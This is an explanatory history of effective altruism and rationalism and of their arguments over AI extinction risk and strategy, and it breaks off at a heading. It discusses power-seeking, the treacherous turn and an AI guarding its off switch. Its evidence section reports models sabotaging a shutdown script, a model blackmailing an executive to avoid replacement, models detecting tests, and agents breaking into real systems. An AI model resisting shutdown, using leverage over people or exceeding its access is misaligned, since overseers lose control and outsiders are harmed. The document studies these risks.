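# Effective altruists and rationalists on existential risk from AI and on public campaigning

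## Who effective altruists and rationalists are, and what they fear from AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. The rationalists are a community that grew around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet forum LessWrong. They try to reason better, and they began worrying about artificial intelligence (AI) early. The two groups overlap so heavily that outsiders often take them for one. Together they did much to make human extinction from AI a subject of research, funding and policy. For about twenty years most of them preferred technical work and quiet influence to public campaigns. Since 2022 they have argued openly over whether that was a mistake.

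### From charity evaluation to AI

EA's roots go back to an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Reasonable people agree that one should ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, and Singer argued that they should also give up comforts to save lives in foreign countries, because distance should make no moral difference. The practical work began in 2007, when, as The Standard recounts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell. Charity raters at the time looked at overheads and executive pay, whereas GiveWell asked how much good a charity did. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away at least 10 percent of their income. A careers adviser, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011, and the Centre for Effective Altruism began in 2012 as an umbrella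 organization for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours.

Effective altruists measure how much good charities do because the differences are enormous. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. GiveWell puts the cost of saving a child's life with insecticide-treated bednets at about $5,500, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one life. So effective altruists look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, such as malaria. The same criteria led many of them to factory farming, and then to pandemics and AI. The risk from AI is neglected, since a few thousand researchers work on keeping advanced systems in line with human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making AI more powerful.

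Effective altruists often rank causes by expected value, which New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* explains as the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If the outcome is everyone's survival, even a fairly small probability yields a very large expected value. This also helps explain the move from bednets to extinction risk.

Much of the movement's money comes from a few rich donors. In 2012 Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, began a partnership with GiveWell that grew into the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, it is EA's largest funder of work on AI risk. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) lists Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, as another patron. Sam Bankman-Fried was a third until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. A court later sentenced him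 to 25 years in prison for fraud, and the affair badly damaged the movement, which had grown steadily until then.

### A forum about reasoning

The rationalists' interest in AI predates their forum, LessWrong. Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, in 2000. From 2006 he wrote on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, with the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 he moved his essays to LessWrong, then a new site. The essays, known as the Sequences, describe common errors in human judgement and recommend Bayes' theorem as a guide to changing one's mind. Under the theorem, confidence in a hypothesis after new evidence should be proportional to one's earlier confidence multiplied by how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Yudkowsky hoped, among other things, that people who reasoned this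 way would think harder about where to donate, and that some of the money would go to his institute.

Yudkowsky also wrote a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction with a scientifically minded hero, and a quarter of the LessWrong users who answered a 2013 survey had found the site through it. Other institutions grew up alongside LessWrong: the Center for Applied Rationality, a MIRI spin-off that teaches thinking techniques in workshops, and Slate Star Codex, a blog by the LessWrong contributor Scott Alexander. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* page lists existential risk among the community's interests, along with cognitive bias and Bayesian epistemology.

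### How far the two coincide

The two movements were closely linked from the start. Anthis, in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, writes that EA formed between 2008 and 2012 from at least four communities, including GiveWell and, earliest of all, the Singularity Institute with LessWrong. *Focusing on helping the worst-off instead of empowering the best* adds the Oxford organisations and Felicifia, a small forum for utilitarians. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 percent had first heard of EA through LessWrong, though by 2020 the share had dropped to 8.2 percent. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession* (2023) describes "distinct but overlapping groups" in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members worked together, invested in one another's companies and shared houses.

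*Why should EA care about rationality and vice versa* describes effective altruists as asking how to do as much good as possible and rationalists as asking how to think clearly, though it calls this an idealisation. A rationalist can be quite selfish. Members who compare the two groups also tend to say that rationalists defer less to experts, care less about animals and rate the danger from AI higher, but these are unreliable impressions. By 2024 some effective altruists wanted more distance from rationalists. Kulveit (2024), in *Distancing EA from rationality is foolish*, objected to calls for a separation and noted that Good Ventures had stopped funding work connected with the rationality community.

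Neither group is large. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA* cites a 2019 estimate of about 2,300 engaged and 6,500 active effective altruists. The movement's introduction mentions tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries, but this includes everyone who has applied the ideas.

### What the main terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if everyone survived it. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed hundreds of millions would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt.

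Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a main moral priority of our time. If trillions of people may live after us, extinction would prevent their lives as well as end ours. A person can worry about AI without being a longtermist, or the reverse, though people often assume the two go together. Somebody who expects dangerous AI within twenty years has reason enough to fear for people already alive.

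Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Effective altruists sometimes set a higher aim, asking in their introduction how AI systems can keep furthering human values even once they equal or surpass humans. The two aims are very different, since an AI system that faithfully carried out a dictator's wishes would be aligned by the narrower standard.

Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and misinformation. AI ethics, a separate tradition of research and advocacy, is chiefly concerned with these harms, and also with who holds power over AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety ought to include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, from bias to catastrophe. They find that AI safety researchers often talk and act as if the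 field dealt only with catastrophes from future systems.

### Three feared outcomes

"AI risk" covers at least three different fears, and a reader who runs them together will misread a good many of the arguments.

The fear most closely tied to Yudkowsky is that AI will escape human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the usual argument for it. As AI systems become more capable, they will act with less supervision and pursue goals over longer periods. Those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because systems with very different aims would all tend to accumulate resources, which make almost any goal easier to reach. The argument also draws on two known failures of training. The first is that developers reward the wrong thing. For example, a boat in a racing game that earns points for hitting targets may circle and hit them forever without finishing the race.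 The second is that a system learns the wrong lesson from the right reward. An agent that has always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level may learn to run right, and keep doing so after someone moves the coin.

These are toy cases. Effective altruists and rationalists differ widely on how likely such failures are to persist in far more capable systems, and on how likely developers are to catch them in time. *Effective altruism in depth* warns that if things go badly, humans would have as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs.

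One fear is that a small group could use AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems could do their work, a would-be ruler would need far fewer willing humans. Alignment in the narrow sense of making AI do what its owners want would not prevent this, and might even help a plotter, who needs obedient machines. Scholars of AI ethics also worry about private concentrations of power, so this fear is closer to theirs than the fear of runaway machines is. Critics have also raised this concern about effective altruists themselves. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader reprinted from The Economist, expresses alarm that many of those in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with the technology.

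**Catastrophic misuse** happens when someone outside the company, perhaps a terrorist group or a hostile state, uses a working system to do enormous damage. The standard examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks. Effective altruists had studied pandemics for years before AI could help anyone start one, and they point out in their introduction that nothing rules out a disease more infectious than the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and as deadly as smallpox.

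The remedies differ and can conflict. A company that restricts access to its strongest model makes misuse harder, but it also leaves a very powerful tool in a few hands, which people who fear a seizure of power want to avoid. Slowing development gives people more time to prevent loss of control, but it does little about a model that criminals already have.

### The inside game and public campaigning

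People who share all three fears can still disagree about what to do. Those who play the inside game seek influence through research, private advice and jobs in government and AI companies. Effective altruists helped to set up alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who took the danger seriously would be present when engineers designed the systems. Some also helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic. The Economist judges in an editorial that, by adding competitors, they probably sped up the technology they feared.

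Public campaigning means trying to influence mass opinion through open letters, the media, protest, petitions and elections. MIRI turned to campaigning after spending most of its history on technical research. By 2024 its leaders had made public communication a priority, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* also reached a wide audience, but it was not campaigning, because it argued for alignment research without asking readers to march or petition.

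### Who can speak for them

Nobody can commit either community to a policy. EA has no leader or spokesperson, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He said global health and development has for many years received much more money. 80,000 Hours' *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022) presents EA as a way of thinking that is not tied to any particular way of doing good. The rationalists are even more loosely organized, with a forum, some blogs and a few nonprofits. It is also hard to say who is a member. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he is not part of EA, though AFP describes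 him as a key figure in its early days.

Surveys, funders' decisions and the views of leading writers are all evidence of what effective altruists believe, but each has faults. Surveys reach ordinary members, but only those who choose to answer. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports lukewarm views on longtermism among effective altruists, which few people would guess from the movement's best-known books. For the rationalists, the nearest equivalent is LessWrong's irregular census, which the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) recommends as the best view of who is in the community. Funders' decisions are harder to fake than opinions, since money spent on one cause cannot go to another. But a grant from Coefficient Giving reflects the judgement of its staff and of one very rich couple, and most effective altruists have no say in it. Leading writers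 such as Yudkowsky and MacAskill shape what others think, but Yudkowsky's views are a poor guide to those of the average effective altruist.

Any claim about "most effective altruists" has to be based on a survey, and grant records are needed to show where the movement puts most of its money. A famous member's writing represents only that member's view unless there is evidence that others share it.

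Personal ties are weaker evidence than any of these. In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called on the government to slow the automation of AI development. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* treats the letter as part of a premeditated effort by effective altruists, and relies heavily on the organisers' past jobs, donors and EA Forum accounts. Such links show that the organisers moved in EA circles and that EA money reached some of their projects, but not that anybody agreed on a plan, let alone that the 1,300 signatories were carrying one out.

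## 2000 to 2021: two arguments about how dangerous AI is

Yudkowsky's warnings about AI began as a correction of his own plans. In 1996, aged about seventeen, he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good had proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would then spot further improvements, and so on (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Yudkowsky decided at once to spend his life bringing this about. When somebody asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he thought it obvious that a far greater intelligence would have far better ethics, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics. He tells the story in an autobiographical essay, *My Childhood Death Spiral*.

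A year later Yudkowsky had an argument for going at full speed, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, and since they have failed to discover it, they should build a superintelligence that can. To him, anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity was claiming either that this was right or that nothing was right, and neither claim was a reason not to build it. In the essay, he finds more faults in this argument than he can count. The most important one for AI is the assumption that any mind, however it was built, would feel bound by what humans mean by "right".

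In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky described design features meant to make an AI benevolent, but he still thought of friendliness as a precaution. A science fiction story he was trying to write changed his mind in 2002. Its plot involved a physical effect that narrowed the range of possible outcomes without any thinking. He already had two examples of processes that steer towards particular results, natural selection and human intelligence, and the invented one helped him see what they had in common. An optimization process, in his phrase, squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible, and it can be any region. He writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and killed everybody in the process.

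In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that he then had to say "I'm not ready", which lost him much status in a field that respected people with code to show. He also resolved not to proceed until he knew it was safe. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have no effect. He preferred to make the first powerful system as safe as possible, whoever built it. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness was not a module that somebody could add to a finished design.

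This history relies on Yudkowsky's memory, and he admits he is unsure of the order of events and even the years. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby's short guide to the essays, puts the last step in 2003.

### Why Yudkowsky expects disaster

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the lesson of 2002, that a system can be very good at reaching its goals whatever they are. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the example of suicide chess, in which players try to lose. A program built to lose at chess will not conclude, as it gets smarter, that it should be winning or reducing poverty. The example shows only that intelligence and decent goals can be separate in principle. They might still go together in practice, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers.

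So Yudkowsky also has to show that developers will fail to give AI the right goals. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that most possible goals would be very bad for humans, and that most states of the world a superintelligence might aim for are incompatible with human life. On this view, not knowing what such a system would pursue is no reason to feel safe. But developers do not pick goals at random, and the share of bad goals among those that training produces may differ greatly from their share among all possible goals. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* answers that developers are far from being able to choose a superintelligence's goals at all.

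Nate Soares explained why a system with odd goals would be dangerous, and not merely useless, in a talk at Google that MIRI adapted for effective altruists. His example was the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. Suppose the broom scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Its expected score is then *p*, the probability that the cauldron ends up full. The broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so another bucket of water always raises *p* a little, and flooding the room doesn't lower the score. If the broom has an off button, pressing it lowers *p*, so a broom clever enough to understand the button has a reason to keep people away from it. The tendency to accumulate resources arises for the same reason. MIRI stresses that this requires only competence at reaching a goal, not a human-style desire for dominance.

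The last step is that nobody gets a second chance. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that Yudkowsky published in June 2022, does not claim that alignment would be impossible with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Developers can retrain a weak system that misbehaves, but the first system strong enough to take over has to work, because nobody will be able to correct it if it doesn't. Yudkowsky compares the situation with the early decades of neural networks, when researchers used a mathematical function called the sigmoid and only much later discovered and adopted a simpler one, the ReLU. Alignment may have equally simple solutions, but people will have to make their "first critical try" without them.

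These claims imply that disaster is almost certain because, if they are true, it is the normal result. To avoid it, developers have to hit a small target in a system they do not understand, without first being able to learn from failure. If five independent things all have to go right and each has a 50 percent chance, the probability of survival is about 3 percent. When AI researchers told Yudkowsky that he could not be sure they would fail, he thought they sounded like people asking how he could be so sure they would not win the lottery.

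The near certainty, however, applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with roughly today's understanding. MIRI has said that its research scientists currently believe smarter-than-human AI developed this decade would result in "an unprecedented catastrophe".

Other people who worry about AI most often disagree with Yudkowsky about how fast it will improve. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long online debate about AI systems that improve their own capabilities. Yudkowsky thought one project could quickly get far ahead of all the others. Hanson expected many small improvements spread across many firms, as in the rest of the economy. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, takes a view closer to Hanson's. He expects AI to improve itself mostly by doing research and development much as humans do, according to quotations collected by Longterm Wiki. He also objects that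 Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is difficult comes largely from his own attempts at it, when society has put very little effort into the problem. If Christiano is right, people will have years of practice on moderately capable systems before the first critical try.

### Bostrom and the passage into effective altruism

Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, put these ideas into a form that academics and effective altruists could use. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press, included Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The chapter, which Yudkowsky (2006) had circulated in draft, opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists his work on a runaway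 intelligence explosion as an influence on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary that both communities still use. He called the independence of intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis, and his version, like the chess example, concerns only what is possible in principle. He used "instrumental convergence" for the idea that resources and self-preservation are useful for many different goals. In a "treacherous turn", a system behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaviour would get it switched off, and stops behaving well once it is strong. He also gave the speed dispute a rough formula, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort and skill applied to improving the system divided by how hard it is to improve. If the AI does more and more of the work itself, and improvement does not get harder at the same pace, the rate of improvement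 rises.

These ideas eventually persuaded some early sceptics, including Holden Karnofsky. In 2012, while still running GiveWell, he gave his reasons for doubting Yudkowsky's organization in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought an AI programmed to maximise even a carefully chosen goal would be extremely dangerous. He also thought that the institute had neglected "tool" AI, which answers questions and leaves people to act, much as a map program suggests a route without driving the car, and that the institute's scenario required many separate things to be true. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered with clear written arguments. *Superintelligence* later supplied many of these. By 2016 Karnofsky had made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy.

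### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy in April 2021, and it has the structure that Karnofsky called for in his last complaint. Carlsmith breaks the danger into six premises, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. He sets a deadline of 2070 because he and many readers can expect to live to see whether he was right.

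The systems he has in mind have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. Their picture of the world is accurate enough to include what they would gain by having power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
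| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

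The incentives premise allows for Karnofsky's tool AI. Carlsmith gives a 20 percent chance that planning and strategic awareness will not be very useful, so that collections of specialised systems will handle most tasks. He uses "incentive" loosely, so if people want tables and the only ones anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer non-flammable ones.

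Carlsmith is least sure about how hard it is to build safe systems. He thinks a system that would never seek power would be very hard to build. But developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it will actually encounter, and training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that. Testing should catch many failures unless the system hides them. But a company may deploy a system that may be unsafe because it is profitable, or because a less careful rival is about to deploy one.

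The probabilities near the end are lower because he hopes people will react. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. Early accidents could lead to recalls, laws and even global bans. He points out that nuclear accidents held back nuclear power and that ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans. But he says this could fail if AI improves too fast for anyone to react, if safe systems cost more than unsafe ones, or if a system behaves well for years after deployment because open defiance is not yet worth the risk.

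The total is sensitive to each of these guesses. If the others stay the same, raising the probability that safe systems are much harder to build from 40 to 80 percent doubles the total to about 10 percent, and lowering it to 10 percent reduces the total to 1.3 percent. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for all the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

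Yudkowsky objects to calculations of this kind in general, and calls the mistake the multiple stage fallacy. He argues that people hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100 percent, so a long enough list of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Someone who gave all six premises 95 percent would still get only 74 percent. Carlsmith takes the worry seriously and reworked the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent. He again got about 5 percent, though he concedes that he was already used to his earlier numbers. He also notes that the product is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. But he gives reasons the estimate could be too high as well. He distrusts very specific stories about the future, and most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

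Carlsmith accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument, including the claim that power is useful for most goals. Carlsmith puts the risk at 5 percent and Yudkowsky puts it near certainty, mostly because they disagree about whether ordinary training can produce good enough behaviour and whether people will get to learn from failures before one of them is final.

### Doubts from inside and nearby

David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre close to EA, argued against the idea of explosive growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a 2022 working paper that *Philosophical Studies* later published. He thinks the record suggests that each improvement makes the next one harder, while defenders of an explosion assume that it makes the next one easier, or at least no harder. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the density of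 computer chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with many parts also speeds up only as much as its slowest part allows, and chips run into physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for instance in chess.

Suppose a system's first round of self-improvement adds 10 units of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each round adds more than the last, there is no such ceiling. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson replied in 2025 that in AI software, as opposed to chips, doubling research effort may well have more than doubled efficiency, in which case automated research could accelerate itself for a while. The data are thin, and nobody knows how long that would last.

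Thorstad's objection weakens Yudkowsky's argument much more than Carlsmith's, since Carlsmith says he puts less weight than others on recursive self-improvement. Even if AI improved slowly, power-seeking systems could accumulate influence over decades. Thorstad has separately complained that Carlsmith does too little to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, rather than just find some power useful. This complaint seems fair, because the broom example shows that a system can have a reason to guard its button, but not how many real systems will resemble the broom.

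In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed the claim that alignment is hard. They pointed out that developers can read and alter every number inside a neural network and can run it as often as they like in conditions they choose. Parents and governments have nothing like this access to people, yet most people turn out reasonably well. Belrose and Pope also expected AI to learn human values early in training, because the text it learns from is full of them. They put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent.

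In 2024 they turned to the claim that most possible goals are bad. They argued that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never work on new data, because most functions that fit a set of training examples give nonsense everywhere else. Networks do work on new data, so training must heavily favour some solutions, and we learn very little by counting the possibilities. This seriously weakens any case that rests on counting alone. But it does not show that training favours the goals developers want, since the agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin had also found a simple solution that fitted its training.

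Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered the 2023 essay on LessWrong. He wrote that even if alignment has an easy technical solution, people might not use it, so an easy solution would not show that the overall risk is low. He also doubted that the argument would apply to future systems trained very differently from today's language models. Critics add that people can be able to read billions of numbers without knowing what they mean.

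### Which premises the recent evidence touches

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows Carlsmith's premises closely and provides a useful baseline. It finds the evidence concerning but inconclusive, and identifies no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes. It also lists as a precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and be able to tell training from deployment. A system that cannot do this will have difficulty limiting its bad behavior to times when no one is watching.

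Much of the evidence since then bears on Carlsmith's first two premises. In July 2025, experimental AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In what Longterm Wiki lists as a formal bet, Yudkowsky had given this more than a 16 percent chance by the end of 2025, and Christiano had thought it less likely. AI companies now also sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the incentive to build them is hard to deny. If both premises are taken as certain, Carlsmith's other numbers give a risk of about 10 percent, which is alarming but still far from Yudkowsky's view.

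Other experiments also bear on the safety premise, but they are harder to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would soon shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. This looks more like confusion about instructions than a drive to survive, though an agent that disables its off-switch out of confusion is still worrying. The same year Anthropic tested sixteen models in fictional office scenarios. In one, Claude Opus 4 found evidence that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and it blackmailed him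 in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. Joe Needham and colleagues also reported in 2025 that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, which is relevant to the precondition in the 2023 review.

These situations were staged, but in the summer of 2026 agents under evaluation broke into the computer systems of real organizations. It is now hard to argue that AI agents will not take harmful steps nobody asked for. No incident so far has come close to causing a trillion dollars of damage, and no observation yet shows whether such failures would grow enough to disempower humanity. Yudkowsky's claim about the first critical try is even harder to test, because it concerns systems that do not exist. A decade of good behavior from weaker models would not refute it, and critics reasonably fault him for this.

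### What each estimate recommends

If extinction is nearly certain, most ordinary precautions look pointless. A research programme that cuts a 95 percent chance of extinction by a tenth still leaves it above 85 percent. *The problem* therefore concludes that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence. MIRI (2024) proposed an "off-switch" as a step towards that. Governments would identify the relevant parties, track the hardware involved and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored places. They would also agree in advance on who could order a shutdown and how. MIRI hoped that people who opposed a full ban might support this, since it would also help with smaller accidents.

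The balance is different if the risk is 5 or 10 percent. A permanent halt would give up whatever AI can do for medicine and poverty, and there would be a 95 or 90 percent chance that no catastrophe would have happened anyway. Carlsmith's report does not discuss remedies, but its premises suggest where they might work. Alignment research could make safe systems easier to build. Testing requirements and liability rules for only the most capable agents could make companies less willing to deploy ones that might be unsafe. If measures like these halved two of the six probabilities, the overall risk would fall from about 5 percent to about 1.3 percent.

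A 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe is still an enormous risk, especially if one counts the people who would otherwise live in the future. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's figure can therefore consistently support a temporary pause if its drawbacks are small enough. Selective rules also require governments and companies to cooperate, and Carlsmith was pessimistic about that. He expected the less responsible developers to deploy risky systems first and the others to come under pressure to follow.

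## 2000 to 2021: why the movement chose research and quiet influence

Even the people with the gloomiest estimates were turning away from publicity when the field began to grow. When MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, it ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught rationality alongside its research. MIRI (2013) announced that other organisations had taken over both activities. It had consulted more than 20 outside advisers and would now do less outreach and turn to mathematical research. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI's director planned to cut outreach further and leave most of it to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, and to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

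MIRI still cared what influential people thought. When a critic complained that MIRI did little of value, Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) that its networking had won positive attention from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Russell. The plan was to persuade scientists, founders and donors, who would then persuade everyone else.

### The Puerto Rico conference

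The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that began work in 2014, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee with senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the event. Much of the programme dealt with jobs, driverless cars and legal liability. On Sunday afternoon, Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg joined the panel.

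A few days later FLI published an open letter. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford wrote the first draft. The signatories wanted more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". They did not ask anyone to slow down, which helps explain why DeepMind's founders and Yudkowsky could both sign. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted just over 70 scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, and the total eventually passed 8,000.

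Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research grants. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". His explanation came close to summarizing the movement's strategy, in which a closed meeting had produced a respectable consensus that then attracted money. Open Philanthropy helped fund the grants, but only because a panel of experts would choose the winners.

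### A seat on OpenAI's board

In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting it $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) justifies the grant mainly by the partnership with OpenAI, and only secondarily by the money. It argues that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that studied risk without building AI. Close ties to such a company would also make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of researchers who cared about it. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and early analysis of policy problems.

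Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought secrecy might prove necessary to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 it no longer saw a clear disagreement. It also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy's judgement was therefore not independent, though the disclosure let readers take that into account.

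Critics immediately noticed the size of the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be gaining an endorsement from people known for worrying about AI. That October, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of the OpenAI grant (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

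It is hard to tell what the seat achieved. In early 2018 OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of only four directors, so he had real formal power. Someone answering the EA Forum question *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but added that it is rarely possible to show what a single director changed. That is true, but it also means that supporters of the grant have little evidence to cite.

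### Careers in companies and government

80,000 Hours turned the same reasoning into careers advice. Its 2017 *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, estimated that less than a tenth of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later. Brundage directed readers to think tanks, to the White House science office and the defence and intelligence agencies, and to DeepMind and OpenAI. He argued that the higher people rose in a government or a major AI company, the more chance they would have to shape policy as the technology matured. He was confident in recommending jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI only in areas such as safety, policy and security.

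On an 80,000 Hours podcast, Jan Leike, a research scientist at DeepMind, advised listeners who wanted to join him to take the harder mathematics and computer science courses, publish a paper before applying for a PhD, and find a supervisor with plenty of time.

Newcomers to policy also heard that they should not push for anything in particular yet. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an 80,000 Hours career review from about 2021, advises people to spend their first few years doing research, learning how government works and meeting others in the field, because it is easy to make things worse by accident. The review refers to the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several groups can act without the others' consent. Suppose publicising a danger would do harm, and each of ten groups has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it would help. If they judge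 independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. This gave cautious people a reason to defer to one another, but it also makes a good campaign hard to start, because anyone who favours it has to treat the others' silence as evidence against it.

### The case against publicity

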